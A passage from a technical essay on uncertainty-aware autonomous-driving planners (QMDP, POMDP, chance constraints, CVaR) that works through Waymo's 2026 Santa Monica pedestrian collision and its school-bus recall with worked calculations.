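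All three replies depend on the planner finding the hazard. A sample of 1,351 futures, the number used by Safe Horizon MPC, would miss a one-in-10,000 event 87% of the time. Nyberg and colleagues criticise sampling-based POMDP solvers for handling rare events poorly, and Hubmann concedes that such a solver can miss important futures. When *Vec-QMDP* refines its trajectory, it partly addresses this by sampling dangerous intentions of visible road users more often and giving those samples less weight. The dangerous cases then appear in the sample but still have little effect on the average. A reachable set includes dangerous cases however rare they are.

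### Moving to see more

A car can also move to improve its view. At a T-junction, a parked truck may hide too much of the road for the car to go safely, and waiting will not improve the view. If the planner ignores what the car will see later, the set of places where a hidden vehicle could be keeps growing over the planning horizon until it blocks every path across. In *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021), such a planner always froze at a simulated junction, while one that predicted what the car would see edged into the junction and accelerated when the road was clear.

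Hubmann builds this foresight into a POMDP. In the model, each hidden lane may contain a phantom vehicle, which starts at the edge of the car's view and moves at 1.3 times the speed limit. The phantom is infinitely long so that it can represent any number of vehicles. For each simulated action, the planner calculates how much more of the lane the car would see. The more it would see, the more likely a phantom is to drive into view in the simulation. The policy can then include one branch for stopping and another for crossing.

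Other planners apply the idea to pedestrians. Zhang (2024), in *Efficient and Anticipatory Behavior Planning under Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving*, adds phantom road users at crosswalks and bus stops and checks the plans against RSS. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) treats the existence of a pedestrian behind an obstacle as one of the planner's uncertainties.

Hubmann tested the planner at a junction where the corner of a house blocked the view, with an empty road and with a hidden car starting from seven different positions. On average, the planner crossed in 12.1 seconds, compared with 11.5 for a planner that knew where the hidden car was and 14.2 for one that considered only its current view. Hubmann reports that this last planner was 30% slower than the tested one, but the published times give about 18%. When a moving vehicle blocked the view instead, foresight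 made a clear difference in only one of the seven positions, because the vehicle soon drove away.

In another test, the car could not see enough from its normal path to turn left, and it got stuck. When Hubmann also allowed sideways movement, the car moved over, saw past the obstruction and turned. However, Hubmann had added a bonus for a larger view to the reward function, because the combined problem was very hard to solve in real time. The test does not show that the search would have found the benefit of looking without that bonus. The planner also relies on a collision penalty, and Hubmann acknowledges that it has no formal safety guarantee.

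### What QMDP leaves out

Edging forward is worthwhile because of what the car will know afterwards, and the QMDP heuristic cannot account for this. It scores an action by

Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) · Q_MDP(s, a)

where Q_MDP(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and knowing the full state from then on.

Suppose a parked truck blocks the ego vehicle's view at a junction, and there is always a 10% chance that the truck is hiding an approaching car. The penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and 1 point for each second of delay. Edging forward takes two seconds and reveals the road. If a car is coming, the ego vehicle then has to wait five more seconds. Staying at the line for a second reveals nothing.

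| Action | Actual expected cost | Expected cost under QMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Go now | 100 | 100 |
| Edge forward, then decide | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Stay for one second, then choose again | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Edging forward is the best action, at 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5 points. But QMDP gives staying a higher value, because it assumes that the uncertainty about whether the road is clear will disappear after one second. A second later, the view is still blocked and the calculation gives the same result, so the car never moves. Lauri and colleagues describe a similar weakness in a junction planner that predicts drivers' intentions without solving the POMDP.

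The same assumption can make a car take too much risk. Hubmann calls QMDP overconfident and unsafe. For example, a car approaching a blind corner may put off braking because QMDP assumes the next step will reveal whether anyone is there.

QMDP's advantage is speed. It assumes that uncertainty disappears after the first action, so each sampled future becomes a separate search, and a processor can run many of them at once. *Vec-QMDP* divides 64 futures among eight processor threads, each handling eight in lockstep. It achieved its best scores on nuPlan, a large driving benchmark, with 14 milliseconds of planning. A parallel POMDP planner took 259 milliseconds and a serial one took 503. *Vec-QMDP* also explored 227 to 1,073 times as many simulated branches per millisecond as the serial planner, with the largest difference in dense traffic.

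The shortcut did not make driving less safe on the nuPlan benchmark. On regular scenes, *Vec-QMDP* scored 99.4 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, compared with 98.7 for the parallel POMDP planner. On difficult scenes, the scores were 96.8 and 96.3. But nuPlan supplies the positions of other road users, and *Vec-QMDP* models uncertainty only about where they will go, so the results do not show how it would handle a junction where the car has to move forward to see.

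*Vec-QMDP* acknowledges that its planner cannot fully plan to gather information, although frequent re-planning lets the car react to what it happens to see. A bonus for reducing uncertainty can help. In a standard test problem where a rover checks rocks before sampling them, the planner earned a reward of 16.8 in 4.2 milliseconds with such a bonus, while the POMDP solver DESPOT earned 13.4 in 661 milliseconds. In the junction example, any bonus above 1 point would make the car edge forward. The designer has to choose the size of the bonus, as with a collision penalty, and too large a bonus could make the car creep into the junction for a view it does not need.

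## Waymo's Santa Monica collision and school-bus recall

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. From September 2025 onwards, some of its cars drove past school buses that had stopped for children, and in January 2026 another hit a child who ran out from behind an SUV near a school. Both are examples of what a risk limit would have to cover, although no public information shows that Waymo's planner uses one.

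Waymo has disclosed only an outline of its planner. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that the company uses fast and slow AI models to predict what other road users will do, and that it calls the resulting decisions "demonstrably safe". *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, describes features that keep the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. These disclosures include no numerical risk limit and do not show whether the planner solves a POMDP. The calculations below therefore show what a chance constraint would have required, not what Waymo's software computed.

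### The collision of 23 January 2026

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles. The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m., and nobody was on board. It turned left and drove north at 17 mph (7.6 m/s) past five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth vehicle and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV.

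NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes the SUV as double-parked, but the NTSB, which had video, places it in the queue. NHTSA also lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Police said the girl had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

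Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. The NTSB does not give the car's speed inside that zone.

### One mile per hour less

A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v₀ to speed v₁ covers a distance of (v₀² − v₁²) / (2b). Slowing from 17 to 6 mph therefore takes the same distance as stopping from

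√(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph

If the car had been traveling at about 16 mph when it began braking, it would have stopped just as it reached the girl. The braking rate cancels out of the calculation, which assumes only that the car would have braked equally hard over the same distance and that the published speeds are accurate.

The estimate is slightly too strict because it leaves out two facts. First, a slower car travels less distance before its brakes act. Accounting for this, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², raises the critical speed to 16.1 mph. Second, the girl was moving. She came from the car's left, and the right side of its front hit her, so she had already crossed most of its width. A car arriving a moment later might have missed her without stopping.

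### The modelled human driver

According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. If that driver braked as hard as the Waymo car did, they would have started braking about 0.35 seconds later than the car.

This comparison probably comes from NIEON, Waymo's established benchmark at the time, which models an unimpaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Waymo (2026) describes NIEON as a model of when a human might react to a threat, so the comparison does not establish whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph in the first place.

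The main objection comes from Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety. He argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that calling a crash unavoidable ignores how a careful driver responds to the surroundings. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that such a driver would have adapted to the chaos of school drop-off or taken another route. Missy Cummings, a former federal safety adviser, asks Waymo to release the video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

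The published figures are enough for a rough test of Koopman's point. The following table assumes that the girl appears 6.5 m ahead, that the car starts braking after 0.3 seconds and the human driver after 0.65 seconds, and that both brake at 6 m/s². These values reproduce both published impact speeds.

| Speed before braking | Impact speed, Waymo's car | Impact speed, modelled human |
|---|---|---|
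| 25 mph | 21 mph | 25 mph |
| 20 mph | 13 mph | 19 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 10 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

Waymo's car does better than a human driver at every speed where a collision occurs. But a human driving at 12 mph avoids the collision that Waymo's car has at 17 mph. Which driver is safer therefore depends on how fast careful people drive past a school queue, which Waymo's statement does not address.

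In Waymo's defense, Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, points out in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that its cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers, and that a faster car would have done more harm. A human driving at the legal 25 mph would not have started to brake before impact.

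Waymo's Reference Driver (ReD) model could settle part of the argument over the collision. It simulates how a competent driver updates beliefs about other road users and chooses between braking and swerving. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström et al., 2026) presents the research behind it. Unlike NIEON, ReD can represent a driver who slows down before any conflict arises. Starting the simulation before the turn into 24th Street would give an approach speed to compare with the Waymo vehicle's 17 mph. Waymo's June 2026 announcement of the model does not include such a test.

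The federal investigations have not settled the question either. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January to decide whether the car used "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, and whether Waymo's cars keep to posted speed limits there. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its preliminary findings on 3 March. In November, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned the NHTSA evaluation without reporting an outcome.

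### Which belief and which limit allow 17 mph

In a chance-constrained planner, appropriate caution depends on the probability that a child will step out and on the risk limit. In the model used earlier for a parked van, the person is equally likely to step out at any distance up to 50 m ahead. From 17 mph, stopping takes 7.1 m, so the car hits 14% of the people who step out. The limit allows 17 mph as long as

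P(someone steps out) × 0.14 ≤ risk limit

| Risk limit per pass | Highest probability of a child stepping out at which 17 mph is allowed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 14 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 140 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 1,400 |
| 0.001% | 1 in 14,000 |

The speed alone is therefore not enough to determine either number. A planner with a strict limit and a low estimate of the chance that children will appear can drive at the same speed as one with a loose limit and a high estimate. Such a limit may also not have been restricting the car's speed, for example if the car was still accelerating after the turn.

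The outcome is very sensitive to the belief. Under a 0.1% limit, raising the probability from 1 in 142 to 1 in 130 lowers the permitted speed from 17 to 16.1 mph, which is enough for the car to stop in front of the girl instead of hitting her. No one can estimate such a probability to within 10%. At 1 in 20, which seems possible beside a queue of parents dropping off children, the permitted speed would be less than 5 mph.

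The estimated probability depends heavily on which cases it averages over. Very few of the large vehicles that a taxi passes in a day conceal someone about to step out, so a 0.1% limit might never bind, as with other rare hazards. The probability is much higher for SUVs queued outside a school at 8:30. The planner has to infer this from the time, the crossing guard and the other children, which are the circumstances that NHTSA lists. The sight-distance rule, which needs no such estimate, allowed about 12 mph beside a parked van.

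### Why impact speed matters

A limit on collision probability counts a 6 mph contact the same as a 40 mph crash. Suppose one manoeuvre has a 0.2% chance of hitting someone at 6 mph and another has a 0.09% chance of hitting someone at 40 mph. A 0.1% limit rejects the first and permits the second, although the faster impact has 44 times the energy.

Such a limit also doesn't help a planner choose an action once a collision is inevitable. If neither braking nor swerving could have kept the car from hitting the girl, the collision probability was 100% however hard the car braked. A planner that ranked actions only by that probability would have ranked slowing from 17 to 6 mph no higher than staying at 17.

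Some earlier planners, such as *PORCA* and *RACP*, account for crash severity. Companies also report it. Waymo, for example, publishes the share of its crashes in which the vehicles' speed changed by less than 1 mph, but this figure leaves out crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, takes severity into account by averaging the worst outcomes. For a chosen fraction α, such as the worst 2% of cases, the CVaR of a cost X is

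CVaR_α(X) = min over w of { w + E[max(X − w, 0)] / α }

The best w is the cost at which the worst fraction of cases begins. The second term adds the average amount by which those cases exceed w.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a child will appear at the same distance as in Santa Monica, and severity is measured as the square of the impact speed in mph. A car traveling at 17 mph would hit the child at 6 mph, for a severity of 36. At 25 mph, it would hit the child at 21 mph, for a severity of 441. The collision probability is 1% at both speeds. The CVaR over the worst 2% of cases is the average severity in those cases, half of which involve a collision and half of which have zero severity. It is therefore 18 at the lower speed and about 220 at the higher one.

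### A POMDP planner that averages the worst states

Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, published in September, build CVaR into an ordinary POMDP search. Instead of averaging an action's immediate cost over the whole belief, their planner averages it only over the worst fraction of states:

V_α(b) = min over a of [ CVaR_α of c(s, a) for s drawn from b + γ · E[V_α(b′)] ]

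The rest of the search stays the same, so existing planners can use the method by changing only their cost calculation.

Unlike the new method, earlier methods apply CVaR to either the total cost of a run or the value of the next belief. Using the total cost makes the usual step-by-step calculation intractable. Using the next belief's value keeps the recursion, but the error bound can then grow by a factor of 1/α at every step, which is a factor of ten billion over ten steps when α is 10%. The new method's error bound includes 1/α only once, as a factor of ten.

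Pariente and Indelman prove two kinds of bound on the error in the planner's cost estimates. The first covers error from sampling a limited number of future beliefs and does not depend on α. The second covers error from representing a belief with a finite number of particles. It requires a number of particles roughly proportional to 1/α², so moving from the worst 10% to the worst 0.1% would take 10,000 times as many. Neither bound limits how often or how badly the vehicle crashes.

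They tested the method on four simulated tasks with 500 runs each, using the worst 10% of states. The results below are for POMCPOW, one of the two search algorithms they modified.

| Task | Dangerous encounters, average cost | Dangerous encounters, CVaR | Reached goal, average cost | Reached goal, CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation among obstacles | 2.28 | 0.45 | 100% | 100% |
| Pushing an object past an obstacle | 2.79 | 1.66 | 64% | 33% |
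| Laser tag with danger zones | 4.03 | 0.04 | 100% | 100% |
| Pac-Man | 0.90 | 0.57 | – | – |

The laser-tag task shows the method at its best. Entering a danger zone earned 10 points 90% of the time and lost 90 points the other 10%. The average was zero, so the scoring gave the ordinary planner no incentive to stay out.

In the pushing task, the goal lay beyond the obstacle, and the cautious planner often made a detour or gave up. Pariente and Indelman attribute this to the choice of α rather than to a fault in the planner. A street with a queue of school traffic poses a similar problem, because the car can make progress only by passing the places where a child might appear.

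None of the tasks involves traffic. The planners had four seconds per decision, 20 times as long as the left-turn planner of Huang and colleagues, and used only 200 particles, fewer than the theory requires. Pariente and Indelman acknowledge that looking at each step separately may understate the risk of a whole run when costs at successive steps are related. This applies to a hidden child, who can remain a danger for several seconds.

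For rare collisions, CVaR works much like an ordinary penalty. If a collision is less likely than α and all other costs are fixed, it adds its expected cost divided by α to the CVaR. Setting α to 10% therefore has the same effect as multiplying the collision penalty by ten. This makes the planner sensitive to impact speed and to hazards too rare to trigger a chance constraint, but the designer still has to choose the penalty.

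### Why the cars passed stopped school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing, and Texas also requires them to remain stopped. A planner could break these rules even if it estimated collision risk and severity perfectly.

The first case to attract a federal investigation occurred in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) says that a Waymo car came out of a side street, passed in front of a stopped bus near children getting off, turned left around it and drove past its extended stop arm. Schools in Atlanta recorded six violations, and the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19. Claims Journal reports that in one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was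 crossing.

Waymo traced one cause to an interaction between an existing feature, meant to keep its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles, and a software release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software could treat a car that was correctly yielding to a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on. The software had recognised the bus in these cases, so the error lay in the prediction and in the priority given to clearing the way.

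The old feature had apparently worked as long as it received the old predictions. Its past record no longer applied once its inputs changed, as with a safety margin after a distribution shift, although here Waymo's own engineers had made the change.

Waymo updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and on 10 December filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The new software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

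### A wrong answer from a remote agent

The violations continued, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026 that had a different cause. A Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

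The car's perception was uncertain, and the remote agent responsible for resolving the uncertainty gave the wrong answer. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so comparing the car with ordinary human drivers would not have exposed the error. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how companies use remote agents.

The NTSB is also examining a case from 14 January, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another from 25 March. On 6 November, NHTSA closed its first evaluation and opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency says most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes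 that the total is confidential.

That majority shows that the fix did not end the violations, but it may still have reduced them. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, and roughly nine months of school have followed. At a constant rate, about four fifths of the incidents would have come after the fix. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*), but citations count only the violations that somebody recorded and pursued.

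The cause of most of the later incidents is still unknown. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the board's final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in January 2026.

### A duty to stop is not a collision limit

The law requires a driver to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading, whether or not a child is in danger. If the car can see that nobody is near the bus, it might estimate a 0.001% risk of a collision from driving past slowly. A 0.1% limit on collision risk would permit this, and so would a limit 100 times stricter. A limit strict enough to reliably enforce the stop would also keep the car from moving in ordinary traffic.

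In its recall report, Waymo acknowledges that passing a stopped school bus may raise the risk of a collision, but adds that none occurred and that the sensors for detecting pedestrians kept working. These two points concern collision risk and do not make the manoeuvre legal. The absence of collisions is also weak evidence of safety, because 25 passes without one are consistent with a risk of up to 11% per pass.

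A chance constraint can cover the duty if the designer makes passing a bus with active signals a forbidden event in its own right. The planner then has to limit the probability that the signals are active, however low the collision risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car in Austin had been 90% sure that they were. Suppose also that remote agents answer "No" for 2% of buses with active signals and for 98% of the others. After one "No", the probability of active signals is

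0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 15.5%

Under a 0.1% limit, the car would stay where it was until it had three independent "No" answers. That would delay it behind a bus whose signals were off, but a short wait does little harm.

Re-planning creates a further problem because the car must stay stopped for as long as the bus is loading. A planner that reconsiders five times a second makes 150 decisions during a 30-second stop. If each decision had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly telling the car to move, the car would drive on during 14% of stops. Successive errors are rarely independent, but the faulty release failed in a similar way, with cars stopping correctly and then driving on when they should have waited. A safer design would keep the car stopped until it observes that the bus has switched off its lights and retracted its stop arm, even if the car's estimate of whom it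 is holding up changes in the meantime.
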